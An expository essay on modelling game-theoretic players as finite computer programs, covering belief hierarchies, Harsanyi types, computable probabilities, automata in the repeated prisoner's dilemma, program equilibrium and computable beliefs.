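# Rational Players Modelled as Finite Computer Programs with Probability Beliefs about Each Other

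## Games, beliefs and computation: what the model needs

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result also depends on what the others choose. In the standard models, every player holds probabilities about the facts of the situation, what the other players will do, and what those players believe. The models do not limit how much computation players can use to form these probabilities or act on them. Since the 1980s, a small literature spanning economics, logic and computer science has developed on what happens to the theory when each player must be a finite computer program that computes the player's probabilities and chooses the player's actions. Somebody has to choose the program's prior, meaning the probabilities its code fixes before any evidence arrives. The probabilities it then computes may contradict one another, and it can compute probabilities only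 for events with finite descriptions. These difficulties recur throughout the subject, and understanding them requires some game theory and a little theory of computation.

### Games and best responses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game, in its basic form, as a finite set of players, each with a set of actions and a utility function. A player's utility function assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions, with higher numbers for outcomes that player prefers. Each player chooses without seeing what the others choose.

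In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each put down a coin, heads or tails up. Ann wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ. Let the winner gain 1 and the loser lose 1, with Ann's payoff first in each cell:

| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Ann: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Suppose Ann thinks that Bob will show heads with probability q. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Heads therefore gives her q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1), which is 2q − 1, and tails gives her 1 − 2q. Heads is better if q is above one half, tails is better if q is below it, and they are equally good if q is exactly one half. An action with the highest expected utility, given a player's beliefs, is a best response to those beliefs, and a player who chooses one counts as rational. The definition puts no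 condition on q, so Ann can be badly wrong about Bob and still be rational in this sense.

A Nash equilibrium also requires each player's strategy to be a best response to the strategies the others actually use. Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium in which Ann and Bob each choose one side of the coin with certainty, because in every outcome the loser would have done better by showing the other side. Game theorists therefore allow mixed strategies, which give each action a probability. When both players show heads with probability one half, neither can gain by changing strategy, and this is the game's only equilibrium.

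The meaning of the probability of one half is disputed. The players may really toss their coins, or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the probability may represent the opponent's uncertainty, so that Bob's "mixed strategy" is Ann's belief about what he will do. The second reading suits a program with no source of random numbers, because it will do one definite thing that its opponent may be unable to predict.

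Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues define a strategy for play over many rounds as a rule that takes the player's record of past moves and observations and returns a probability for each possible next action (*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, 2024).

### Beliefs about beliefs

We have not yet explained where q comes from. If Ann thinks Bob is rational, q must depend on what she thinks he expects her to do. Suppose she thinks he expects heads. Then he will show tails, so she should too. But if he foresees that, he will show heads, so she should show heads. If he foresees that too, he will show tails, and the argument is back where it started. Each step of this reasoning adds another level of beliefs about beliefs.

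Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, blamed an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" for slow progress in the theory of games with incomplete information, in which some players do not fully know the rules or the payoffs. Player 1 needs an expectation about player 2's payoffs (first-order), an expectation about what player 2 expects player 1's payoffs to be (second-order), and so on without end. Among n players, each needs n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones.

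The whole sequence is now called a belief hierarchy. In matching pennies, its first level is the single number q. The second level is a probability distribution over pairs, each made up of one of Bob's actions and one of his possible first-order beliefs. It has to cover pairs because Ann may want to know how likely Bob is to be rational, which depends on whether his action fits his belief. Separate distributions over his actions and his beliefs would not be enough to work this out. Bob's first-order belief could be any number between 0 and 1, so Ann's second-order belief ranges over uncountably many possibilities, more than an infinite list could hold.

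A player's beliefs at different levels must also agree. If Ann's second-order distribution, summed over everything Bob might believe, gives probability 0.9 to his showing heads, then her first-order belief must also be 0.9. This is one case of coherence, which means that a single player's probabilities agree with the probability axioms and with logic. Coherence also requires that Ann's probabilities for heads and tails sum to one, and that she give the same probability to logically equivalent statements. Meeting these requirements is almost trivial for an idealised player but will turn out to be hard for a program.

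### Harsanyi's types

Harsanyi knew that a mathematician could define the higher-order distributions properly, but he thought any model built on them would be hopelessly cumbersome. *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* likewise says that describing such hierarchies of belief explicitly long hindered the analysis of these games. Harsanyi instead gave each player a type, a label for everything the player privately knows that matters to the game, such as costs, resources or information about rivals. Players know their own types but not the others'. In the notation of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games*, each type has one joint probability distribution over the unknown payoff parameters and the other players' types. Those types have distributions of their own, so the hierarchy can be worked out to any depth needed.

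The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a small example of such beliefs for a coordination game, in which Ann and Bob want the same outcomes. The same probabilities will serve for matching pennies, with heads and tails in place of the original actions and the payoffs of matching pennies in place of the original payoffs. (The payoffs are known to both players here, so the distributions cover actions and types; Harsanyi's own subject was doubt about payoffs, but the machinery is the same.) Ann has one type. Bob has two: the first is certain that Ann will show heads, and the second gives heads a probability of only 0.2. Ann's beliefs about Bob are these:

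| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob is of the first type** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Bob is of the second type** | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Summing each column gives Ann's first-order belief, which is that Bob will play heads with probability 0.9. Her best response is heads, with an expected utility of 0.8. Summing each row gives part of her second-order belief. She thinks it equally likely that Bob is sure she will play heads and that he thinks tails more likely. Since Ann has only one type, both of Bob's types know exactly what she believes, which determines her beliefs at the third level and above.

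The table also shows that Ann thinks it 60 percent likely that Bob will act against his own beliefs, which her first-order beliefs alone would not reveal. Bob wants the coins to differ, so the first type should show tails and the second should show heads. Ann gives probability 0.5 to the first type showing heads and 0.1 to the second showing tails.

Harsanyi made such models usable by supposing that the game opens with a lottery, which draws a type for every player from one joint distribution. Everyone knows the distribution, but each player sees only his or her own draw. The players then know all the rules and are ignorant only of some moves, so the ordinary methods of game theory apply. A Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game yields what he called a Bayesian equilibrium of the original game, in which every type plays a best response given its beliefs.

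The distribution behind the lottery is the common prior. A game has a common prior if there is a single distribution π such that the belief of every type of every player equals π conditioned on that type. Two players' beliefs then differ only because they have seen different things. Harsanyi called such beliefs mutually "consistent", and his *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* proves that such a distribution is essentially unique when it exists.

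Consistency in Harsanyi's sense requires the players to have a common prior, whereas coherence concerns each player's probabilities separately. In any finite model, each player's beliefs can be derived by conditioning some prior, but a common prior exists only if the same prior works for every player. Ann and Bob above are both coherent but have no common prior. Ann's beliefs about Bob are the same whichever side of her coin she shows, so under a common prior her move would be independent of Bob's type. Both of his types would then have to assign the same probability to her showing heads, but one assigns 1 and the other 0.2.

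Theorists dispute how useful it is to assume a common prior, but game theory does not require one. Harsanyi reported a variant of his model, due to Reinhard Selten, that treats each type as a separate player and also works for inconsistent beliefs. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) offers a proof that Bayesian equilibria exist in a wide class of games without a common prior. The main condition is that all the players' beliefs be absolutely continuous with respect to one product measure, which means roughly that every player gives probability zero to any event that has measure zero. Some condition is necessary, since the paper cites a game with finitely many actions that has no Bayesian equilibrium when its types make up the universal type space, a space built to contain every coherent belief hierarchy.

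### What a machine can compute

None of this specifies how a player gets from beliefs to an action. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, describes what economists tacitly assume about rationality, including that a decision maker has an unlimited ability to calculate without error and treats logically equivalent wordings of a problem the same way. We need a definition of calculation to determine which of these properties a program could have.

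The usual model of computation is the Turing machine. It has a tape, endless in one direction and divided into cells that each hold one symbol from a finite alphabet. A head sits over one cell at a time, and the machine is in one of finitely many states. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a fixed table gives the new state, the symbol to write in place of the old one, and whether to move one cell left or right. The tape holds the input at the start. If the machine reaches a designated final state, it halts, and the tape's contents are the output. It may also run forever.

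Mathematicians have proposed many other definitions of computation, and all are equivalent to this one. Church's thesis is the claim that the Turing machine captures what people mean by a calculation. Two facts about these machines matter for games. Each machine's table is finite, so we can list all the machines in a numbered sequence. There is also a universal machine, which takes a description of any machine and an input, and imitates what that machine would do with the input.

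Imitating a machine can't always settle whether it will halt, because the imitation may run for ever. The halting problem is to write one program that takes any machine and any input and always correctly returns "halts" or "runs for ever". Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such program exists. If there were one, called the tester, we could use it to build a second program. This program would take a machine's description and run the tester on that machine, with the same description as the machine's input. It would then loop for ever if the tester returned "halts", and halt if the tester returned "runs for ever". When the second program is given its own description, the tester's verdict about it is false in either case, so the tester cannot exist. The tester's position is like Ann's in matching pennies, where she tries to match Bob's choice, if Bob could see her choice before making his own.

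Rubinstein gives a version closer to a game between programs. No machine can determine, for every opposing machine, whether the opponent will halt when given the first machine's description as input. A player program faces this problem when its opponent can read its code.

### Computable probabilities

Probabilities are real numbers, and most real numbers have infinitely many digits with no pattern. A program cannot print such a number in full, but it may be able to approximate it. Belot's *That Does Not Compute* adopts the definition that a real number is computable if some Turing machine, given any positive whole number n, returns a fraction within 1/n of it. One third, π and the square root of 2 are all computable. Almost all real numbers are not, because there are too many of them to put in a list, even an infinite one, whereas all Turing machines can be listed. Wyeth and colleagues point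 out that no program can carry out the vast majority of strategies for the same reason, since a player who ignores the opponent and follows a fixed endless sequence of heads and tails is in effect writing out a real number in binary.

Even with a computable belief, choosing a best response is less simple than it looks. Let Ann's program be able to approximate q as closely as it likes. If q is 0.51, a good enough approximation will show that heads is better. If q is exactly one half, every approximation leaves room for values on both sides, and a program that waits for certainty before it moves will wait for ever. The sensible repair is to settle for almost the best. If the program stops at an accuracy of 1/400 and goes by what it has, it gives up at most 0.01 in expected utility. Game theory has a matching notion, the ε-equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε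 by changing strategy. With ε at zero it is Nash equilibrium again. (Roy Radner proposed it in the 1970s for a different reason, that people need more than a trifling gain to abandon a habit.)

If Ann and Bob play forever, Bob's moves form an endless sequence of heads and tails, and Ann's prior about Bob is a probability measure on the set of all such sequences. A basic event is the set of all sequences that begin with some finite string, such as "heads, heads, tails". Every other event can be built from basic events by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions, and the probabilities of the basic events determine all the rest. Belot therefore calls a measure computable if a machine, given any finite string and a number n, returns a fraction within 1/n of the probability of that string's basic event.

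If Ann's program starts with a prior that gives probability 1/2 to Bob always showing heads and 1/2 to his tossing a fair coin, then three heads in a row have probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 9/16, and four have probability 17/32. After seeing three heads, the program divides 17/32 by 9/16 and gives another heads probability 17/18. Another program could have a built-in prior that contains only the fair coin. Both priors are computable and both programs are coherent, but the second program would still give heads probability 1/2 after a thousand heads.

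Even when a measure is computable, the probabilities of some events may not be. Number the machines 1, 2, 3 and so on, start each on an empty tape, and consider the event that Bob's first tails comes in a round k for which machine k halts. If Bob tosses a fair coin, his first tails comes in round k with probability 1/2 to the power k. The k-th binary digit of the event's probability is therefore 1 if machine k halts and 0 if it does not. A program that could approximate this probability to any requested precision would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. A program can, however, run more and more machines for longer and longer, and change the k-th digit of its guess from 0 to 1 when machine k halts. The guesses rise towards the right value, but there is no way to tell how close they are, because a machine that has run for a million steps may still halt and change an early digit.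 Numbers that a program can approach only in this way are called limit-computable, which Wyeth and colleagues describe as approximable to "arbitrary but unknown precision".

A Harsanyi type is hard to represent in such a machine because it holds probabilities for every event at every level of the hierarchy, all at once. Belot remarks that specifying an arbitrary probability measure is "infinitary twice over", since there are infinitely many strings and each needs a real number. A table like Ann's avoids this problem, because a program can store a few fractions and multiply them out to any level required. But the table is short only because whoever built it ruled out every other belief Bob might have. It has no row, for example, for a Bob who gives heads a probability of 0.6. A table with a row for every possible hierarchy would be uncountable, so no program could store it.

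A finite program has to compute each probability when asked for it, so most of its probabilities are not stored beforehand, and its answers to different questions may be inconsistent. In 1989, Nimrod Megiddo proposed accepting these answers as the program's beliefs. A few years earlier, the first game theorists to model players as machines had used much simpler devices, which chose actions but held no probabilities.

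## Players as computing machines, 1986 to 2004

A finite automaton is a computing machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. To play a game over many rounds, it needs an action for each state and a table that gives the next state for every move the opponent might make. Two states are enough for tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating in the first round and copying the opponent's previous move from then on. In the mid-1980s economists began to put such machines in the place of players, mostly to study the prisoner's dilemma. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the game these payoffs, with the row player's first:

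| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player one unit more whatever the other does, yet two cooperators do better than two defectors. Idealised players who play the game a known number of times still defect in every round. They defect in the last round because neither can be punished afterwards. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

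### Machines in the repeated game

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a machine has to count the rounds to defect just before the end, and an automaton can count only by using its states. In 1985, as Rubinstein recounts in his textbook, Abraham Neyman let each player choose an automaton with a limited number of states. If the limit grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds, a long enough game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies whose outcome is close to cooperation. The players begin with a short run of moves that serve as messages, and each must repeat the message it receives. If both do so, they cooperate for the rest of the game. Otherwise they defect to the end. Handling the messages takes up states that an automaton would need to count the rounds.

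Rubinstein finds it artificial that players use their moves as a code. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects on more practical grounds that a little noise will destroy cooperation that depends on a pattern complicated enough to "exhaust" the machine.

A second model, in Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986), put no limit on the number of states. Each player cares first about the average payoff and, between machines that earn the same, prefers the one with fewer states. The choice of machine must also remain optimal at every stage of the game. Cooperation can't be the outcome under these conditions. If two automata always cooperate, neither ever enters the states that would punish a defection, so each player prefers a machine without those states, and then nothing deters the other from defecting.

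In both models the automaton carries out a strategy that somebody else has found. Every automaton has a best response that another automaton can carry out, but *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* points out that there may be no automaton that can find it, whereas a Turing machine always can. Megiddo and Wigderson (1986), in *On Play by Means of Computing Machines*, studied the prisoner's dilemma with Turing machines as the players. Turing machines can follow strategies that no automaton can. One example, from *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, is to defect exactly when the opponent has defected more often than cooperated. This requires tracking the difference between the two counts, which in an endless game can outgrow any fixed number of states.

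Megiddo and Wigderson also showed, according to the same paper, that a Turing machine can trivially compute a best response to another one in a finitely repeated game. The method is to try everything. A player in a game of ten rounds has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of moves. The program runs the opposing machine against each sequence, adds up the payoffs and keeps the best. "Trivial" here means only that the calculation is certain to end, since a hundred rounds would require more than 10³⁰ trials. It also depends on the opponent's machine looking at nothing but past moves. (In endlessly repeated games even this guarantee fails, because some computable strategies have no computable best response.)

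### Binmore's case for modelling how players think

The economist Ken Binmore used machines for a larger purpose. He opens *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) by complaining that anyone could quickly name at least ten rival notions of equilibrium for games in which a move may reveal information, each with a serious claim to be the right one. He distinguishes two accounts of how players reach equilibrium. In the eductive account, they reason their way to it, each working out what the others will do while knowing that the others are doing the same. In the evolutive account, they reach it by trial and error over many plays, dropping whatever does badly, without needing to understand the game.

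An evolutive theory needs no model of thought, and Rubinstein later left evolutionary models out of his textbook chiefly because their agents merely react to a changing environment. An eductive theory, by contrast, has to describe how players reason. Sugden's (1991) survey of rational choice theory gives the customary description, which is that the players maximise expected utility and that this is common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This assumption turned out to be weaker than theorists had supposed. Work published in 1984 made clear that it does not imply that players will be in a Nash equilibrium, as Dekel recalls in *Discussion of "Foundations of game theory"*. It also does not justify reasoning backwards from the last round.

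In backward reasoning, a player may have to consider what follows a move that no rational opponent would make. What to expect next depends on the kind of thinking that produced the move, which the assumption that everyone is rational does not help to identify. A model of how players think might help, because one could alter it slightly and see what the altered player does. Dekel takes this to be the reason for Binmore's interest in machines. In the paper Dekel was discussing, Binmore wrote that "it is necessary to model the way players think", and that facing the question of conscious choice squarely would mean modelling the players as computing machines. Binmore (1988), the second part of *Modeling Rational Players*, had already set out to explore what such modelling involves.

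Rubinstein also gives a mathematical reason to use programs. A way of playing may depend on the opponent's way of playing, as in "be nice to nice players and aggressive to the rest". If every such rule counts as a possible player, there must be a player for each function from players to actions. This is impossible if there are at least two actions, because a set always has fewer members than functions from it to those actions. Programs avoid the contradiction because a numbered list can hold them all, and any program can take another's finite text as its input. Binmore suggested games between players who wear their Gödel numbers on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a program's entire text.

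Dekel agreed that the foundations needed work but disagreed that modelling players as machines was the privileged way to do it. He argued that a theorist who assumes people resemble automata relies on intuition just as much as one who makes a psychological assumption. He also thought that the ordinary theory of players with probability beliefs could accommodate the existing work on automata by assuming that players prefer simple strategies. He rejected one of Binmore's main complaints, that this theory leaves no room for choice because each possible state of the world already includes what every player does. Dekel replied that each player can instead be uncertain about a state that leaves out her own action, and that most of the theory still holds with this change.

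### Why no program best responds to everyone

Matching pennies shows that, even when players can read each other's code, no program can always work out what its opponent will do and play the best response. A rational program therefore cannot be defined as one that always does this.

Ann and Bob play once, through programs. Ann's program receives the code of Bob's as input, Bob's receives the code of Ann's, and each must return heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match. Suppose that somebody offers her a program R that best responds to whatever program Bob uses. Bob can then use a program D, which does the following:

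1. It writes out its own code.
2. It runs R on that code. This repeats exactly the calculation that Ann's program is making.
3. If R returns heads, D returns tails. If R returns tails, D returns heads.

Suppose R returns heads when its input is the code of D. The simulation inside D also returns heads, so D shows tails and Ann loses, although tails would have won. If R returns tails, D shows heads and Ann loses again. If R runs for ever, so does D, but R still fails because it never returns a move. The argument holds whether R simulates its opponent or analyses the code in some cleverer way. It assumes, however, that R always gives the same answer to the same input, and later work avoids the contradiction by letting programs randomise.

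Step 1 is possible because a program can contain a copy of part of itself and construct the rest, though it can't contain a complete copy of itself and anything else. Howard's example consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program reproduces its whole text by writing the quoted part twice, first without the quotation marks and then with them.

The strength of the result depends on what happens when a program fails to return a move. The usual definition of a game requires every player to act, so Rubinstein gives each player a default action, which the player takes if the program runs for ever or returns something that is not a move. Suppose that both players in matching pennies default to heads, and that Ann's program simulates Bob's and copies its answer. Against D, neither program halts, so both players show heads and Ann wins. She now has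 a program that best responds to every opponent, but Bob has none. If Bob's default is tails instead, he has such a program and she does not.

Rubinstein's own observation is that both players have a universal best responder whenever the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium. He also gives a game in which the defaults offer no escape:

| | Bob: a | Bob: b |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: a** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
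| **Ann: b** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: c** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Either player takes action b by default if their program doesn't halt. Ann's best response to a is a, and her best response to b is c. Bob's program simulates hers, returns b if hers returns a, and returns a if hers returns c, so in both cases her action is not the best response to his. If neither program halts, both players take b, and Ann gets 0 when c would have given her 2. Yet unlike matching pennies, this game has a Nash equilibrium in definite actions, in which both players choose a.

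Rubinstein doubted that such theorems are the best argument for studying bounded rationality. He thought that limits on time, memory and observation cause more interesting difficulties, and these arise in much simpler cases than a program playing against an opponent that nobody could predict.

### Limits on games and opponents

When Ann plays a, Bob's program in the last example returns b for a payoff of 2, although a would have brought him 3. One might ask why a theory of rational play should have to deal with such an opponent. Anderlini (1990) takes up a version of this question in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*. He first proves that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, and then shows that the result still holds when only machines that optimise in an economic sense are considered. By adding a model of knowledge, he traces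 the failure to a different source, which is that no machine can always decide whether a player is rational.

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, also considers two algorithms that are common knowledge between the players, but reaches a more hopeful result. Rational play is possible, and leads to a Nash equilibrium, if the games are limited to a natural subset of what he calls solvable games and the opponents also use rational algorithms.

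Canning's restriction on games blocks D. His result guarantees a Nash equilibrium, and matching pennies has none in which each program returns one definite side of the coin, so the game cannot belong to his subset. His restriction on opponents gives no clear ground for excluding D. Bob wants the coins to differ, and D makes them differ against any R that returns an answer, as a rational program should. Bob's program in Rubinstein's three-action game, however, gives up a unit of payoff when Ann plays a, so a rule that admits only rational opponents would exclude it.

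Canning also shows that rational play is possible on many other sets of games and opponents, but that each set needs its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them. Someone therefore has to decide before play begins which opponents a program is meant for. This is like choosing a built-in prior, except that it admits or excludes each opponent instead of assigning it a weight.

There may be no general method for finding equilibria, even when there is no opponent's code to analyse. Prasad (2009) proves in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games* that every finite game with computable payoffs has an equilibrium in computable strategies, but that no algorithm can find one for every such game. Approximations of the payoffs may never show which of two actions is better, just as approximations of q could not when q was exactly one half.

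### Programs that recognise a copy of themselves

In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can best respond without predicting its opponent, because defecting is best whatever the opponent does. Howard used programs to ask whether cooperation could still make sense in a single play. Anatol Rapoport had argued in 1966 that it could, because two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, so each should choose as if choosing for both. Howard wanted to examine this idea without getting into free will and backwards causation, so he imagined a tournament in which each program reads its opponent's code before it moves.

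Simulation leads nowhere in this tournament if both programs attempt it, since each waits for the other. Howard's program, MIRROR, only compares texts. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. To recognise its own code it uses the quotation device described above, and Howard printed a working version in 37 lines of BASIC. Suppose that five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect all play one another once. An unconditional defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR gets 2 from each of the four other copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, which makes 13. If everyone uses MIRROR, a small group of invading programs can't exploit them. (R. Preston McAfee had found the same result independently in an unpublished paper of 1984.)

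MIRROR cooperates with too few opponents. If an extra space is added to one line, the altered program will recognise its own copies, but it and the original will defect against each other. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the prisoner's dilemma, so that programs could differ in everything else. He could also write a pair of programs that cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves. He did not solve what he called a genuine problem, which was how to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without being open to exploitation.

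He also considered programs that predict their opponents' moves. A program running on a much faster computer than its opponent can simulate the opponent to the end and then make the same move. The slower program does best to cooperate, because it receives 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. A program could also simulate its opponent for N steps, copy the opponent's move if the simulation produces one by then, and defect otherwise. A large enough N lets the program predict any given opponent, but no single N works for all opponents.

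### Program equilibrium

Howard's tournament can naturally be read as a game in which each player chooses a program and the programs then choose the moves. Rubinstein describes this machine game for two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a self-recognising machine form a Nash equilibrium of the machine game, even though their moves are not an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma itself. If a player switches to any other machine, the opponent's machine defects. Rubinstein contrasts this with the rule "cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates", which does not determine a move when both players use it, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it.

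In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz gave the idea its present name and proved a general theorem about it. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player can gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz credits the principle to John von Neumann's design for a stored-program computer, in which a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His programs can compare files, store values and branch on a condition, but they have no loops, so they all halt. They also cannot run another program's code, so nothing like D can be written in the language.

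Tennenholtz proves that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are both feasible and individually rational. A combination of payoffs is feasible if some combination of mixed strategies produces it, and individually rational if it gives each player at least his or her threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest expected payoff to which the others can hold that player through their choice of mixed strategies, given that the player responds to those strategies as well as possible.

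One direction is immediate, since a player who expected less than the threat point could submit a program that does better. For the other direction, take any feasible and individually rational payoffs, and let every player submit the same program. It contains the mixed strategy that each player should use to produce those payoffs, together with the strategies that hold each possible deviator down to the threat point. When it runs, it compares the other players' programs with its own text. If they all match, it plays its part of the agreed combination. If player i's program differs, it plays its part of the punishment for player i. A single deviator can then get no more than the threat point, and so gains nothing. (A real computer can store the probabilities only to limited precision, which Tennenholtz notes and sets aside.)

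With Howard's payoffs, both threat points in the prisoner's dilemma are 1, because a player who defects always gets at least that much. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, is therefore a program equilibrium, as are mutual defection and many unequal outcomes. For example, if the row player always cooperates and the column player does so half the time, their expected payoffs are 1 and 2.5, and a suitable pair of programs can sustain this outcome in equilibrium. The theorem adds nothing in matching pennies, because both threat points are zero and the payoffs always sum to zero, so each player must get zero.

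Similar theorems, known as folk theorems, had long existed for repeated games, where players can punish a deviation in later rounds. Tennenholtz's programs can punish a deviation in a game played only once, because they detect it in the code before anybody moves. But Tennenholtz's theorem does not help with Binmore's worry about having too many equilibria to choose from, since it replaces the single equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma with a continuum.

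### Code instead of probabilities

Tennenholtz's programs use probabilities only to randomize their own moves. No program in these models has beliefs about other players, because each receives its opponent's code as a certainty. Rubinstein calls this a very strong assumption. In an ordinary equilibrium, he notes, players may have learned from long experience how others behave, but not what algorithm they use.

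Reading an opponent's code does not remove all uncertainty, because a program may be unable to finish working out what the code will do. A player with probabilities could treat the unfinished calculation like any other unknown. Howard's N-step program has no probabilities, and Howard wrote it to defect when its steps run out. This does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies, a program that had no answer after N steps would need Ann's q, the probability that Bob's coin shows heads.

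Probabilities are also missing when a player chooses which program to submit. Suppose Ann must submit either MIRROR or its twin with the extra space, without knowing which Bob has chosen. If she believes with probability q that he submits MIRROR, then MIRROR earns her 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, and the twin earns her 2 − q. She should submit MIRROR if q is above one half and the twin if it is below. Each choice is part of a program equilibrium, and reading code cannot help her choose, because the programs read each other only after both players have committed.

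## Beliefs as the answers of a finite program, 1989

Ann's choice between MIRROR and its twin depends on a probability, and if Ann is a program, she has to compute that probability. Megiddo (1989) studied the beliefs of such machines in *On computable beliefs of rational machines*, three years after his paper with Wigderson. Halpern and Pass (2014) say in *Algorithmic Rationality* that he advocated requiring players' beliefs to be computable.

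They mention the requirement in connection with Robert Aumann's interpretation of mixed strategies as the other players' beliefs, in this case about which program a player uses. Halpern and Pass prove that, under certain conditions, a game between machines has an equilibrium whose probabilities are computable. The players' beliefs are then computable too, and a machine can draw opponents at random in the right proportions. Suppose Bob uses one of three programs with equal probability. The machine tosses a coin to produce the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and stops once the digits show which third of the range the number lies in. It stops with probability one, but no fixed number of tosses is always enough, because T tosses can produce only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵀ, and one third is never such a multiple.

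In *On Probabilistic Machines, Bounded Rationality and Average-Case Complexity*, Megiddo (1994) later showed that a machine's best response may require it to randomise its play, but that a deterministic best response exists if nature's choices are computable.

Requiring beliefs to be computable does not specify how a program holds them. One way is to treat the program's answers to questions as its beliefs. The model described here takes this approach. It is reconstructed from later work on computable probability and machine belief, and Megiddo's own definitions may differ.

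### Asking a program for a probability

Let A be a player program. A query to A has two parts, a finite description of an event and a positive whole number n. A returns a fraction within 1/n of its probability for the event. This extends Belot's definition of a computable measure from basic events to any event that the program can take as input. (Which events have suitable descriptions is a hard question in itself.)

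Suppose A has the prior used earlier, which gives probability 1/2 to Bob always showing heads and 1/2 to his tossing a fair coin. A is asked for the probability, to within 1/100, that Bob's first tails comes in an odd-numbered round. Infinitely many sequences belong to this event, but A can work through the rounds in order. If Bob always shows heads, the event never happens. If he tosses a fair coin, his first tails comes in round one with probability 1/2, in round three with probability 1/8 and in round five with probability 1/32. Multiplying their sum by the prior probability of a fair coin gives 21/64. The probability that Bob is tossing a fair coin and has shown no tails in six rounds is 1/128, so later rounds can add at most that much. This is less than 1/100, so A stops and returns 21/64, or about 0.328. A does not need to find the exact probability, 1/3, which appears nowhere in the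 code.

A's belief is the number that its answers approach as n grows. Exactly one such number exists if and only if the answers for any m and n differ by at most 1/m + 1/n. Suppose a program returns 0.3 when the query allows an error of 1/10, and 0.5 when it allows 1/100. The first answer implies a probability of at most 0.4 and the second implies at least 0.49, so the program has no single belief about the event. If nobody has analysed a program's code, no finite series of tests can establish that its answers always agree, because the next answer might conflict with an earlier one.

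In a simpler kind of query, the program reports only which of two events is more likely. Comparing an event with the outcomes of fair coin tosses can then give a numerical estimate of its probability. The first comparison is with heads on a single toss. If the event is more likely than that, the next comparison is with at least one head in two tosses, which has probability 3/4. Each comparison halves the range in which the probability can lie, so ten comparisons leave a range of about 1/1,000. Classical theorems show that if an agent's comparisons satisfy certain axioms, some probability measure fits them all, but the theorems give no general method for calculating it. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Qualitative Probability* develops a computable version of the theory and supplies an algorithm.

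### Implicit beliefs

Before A receives the query about odd-numbered rounds, its memory contains neither 21/64 nor 1/3. Its belief in the event is an implicit belief, meaning a probability that the code determines but the memory does not contain.

Researchers in artificial intelligence had already met the problem of a finite machine with unlimited beliefs. Doyle (1989) observed in *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation* that most theories of ideal action require an agent to hold infinitely many opinions, whereas every state of a computer must have a finite description. He therefore separated manifest beliefs, which are stored in memory, from constructive beliefs, which the agent works out each time it needs them. A's belief about odd-numbered rounds is constructive.

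The word "implicit" had another meaning in that field. In 1984, Hector Levesque had distinguished explicit beliefs, which an agent assents to without prolonged thought, from implicit beliefs, which are everything that follows logically from the explicit ones. The two meanings can give different results. Suppose a program stores the rules of arithmetic and a definition of prime numbers, but gives up early on hard questions and returns 1/2 when asked whether 97 is prime. Its implicit belief is then 1/2 in the query model, although in Levesque's sense it implicitly believes that 97 is prime.

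In *A computational model of belief*, Kaplan and Schubert (2000) also use arithmetic to show where belief stops. Most people will claim to have known all along that twelve is not prime, even if they never considered it before, but will say that they had to work out whether 97 is. Kaplan and Schubert count something as a belief only if the agent can see that it is true "with no conscious effort". Their model gives every agent a belief machine, which has an initial state and two functions. TELL takes the current state and a new sentence, and returns the next state. ASK takes the current state and a sentence, and returns yes or no. ASK may make inferences before answering, but it must answer in a finite time. The machine may store its information in any form, such as sentences, diagrams or algorithms.

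If ASK also takes a required accuracy as input and returns a fraction instead of yes or no, the belief machine becomes a program of the same kind as A. The condition that the machine must always answer will matter later.

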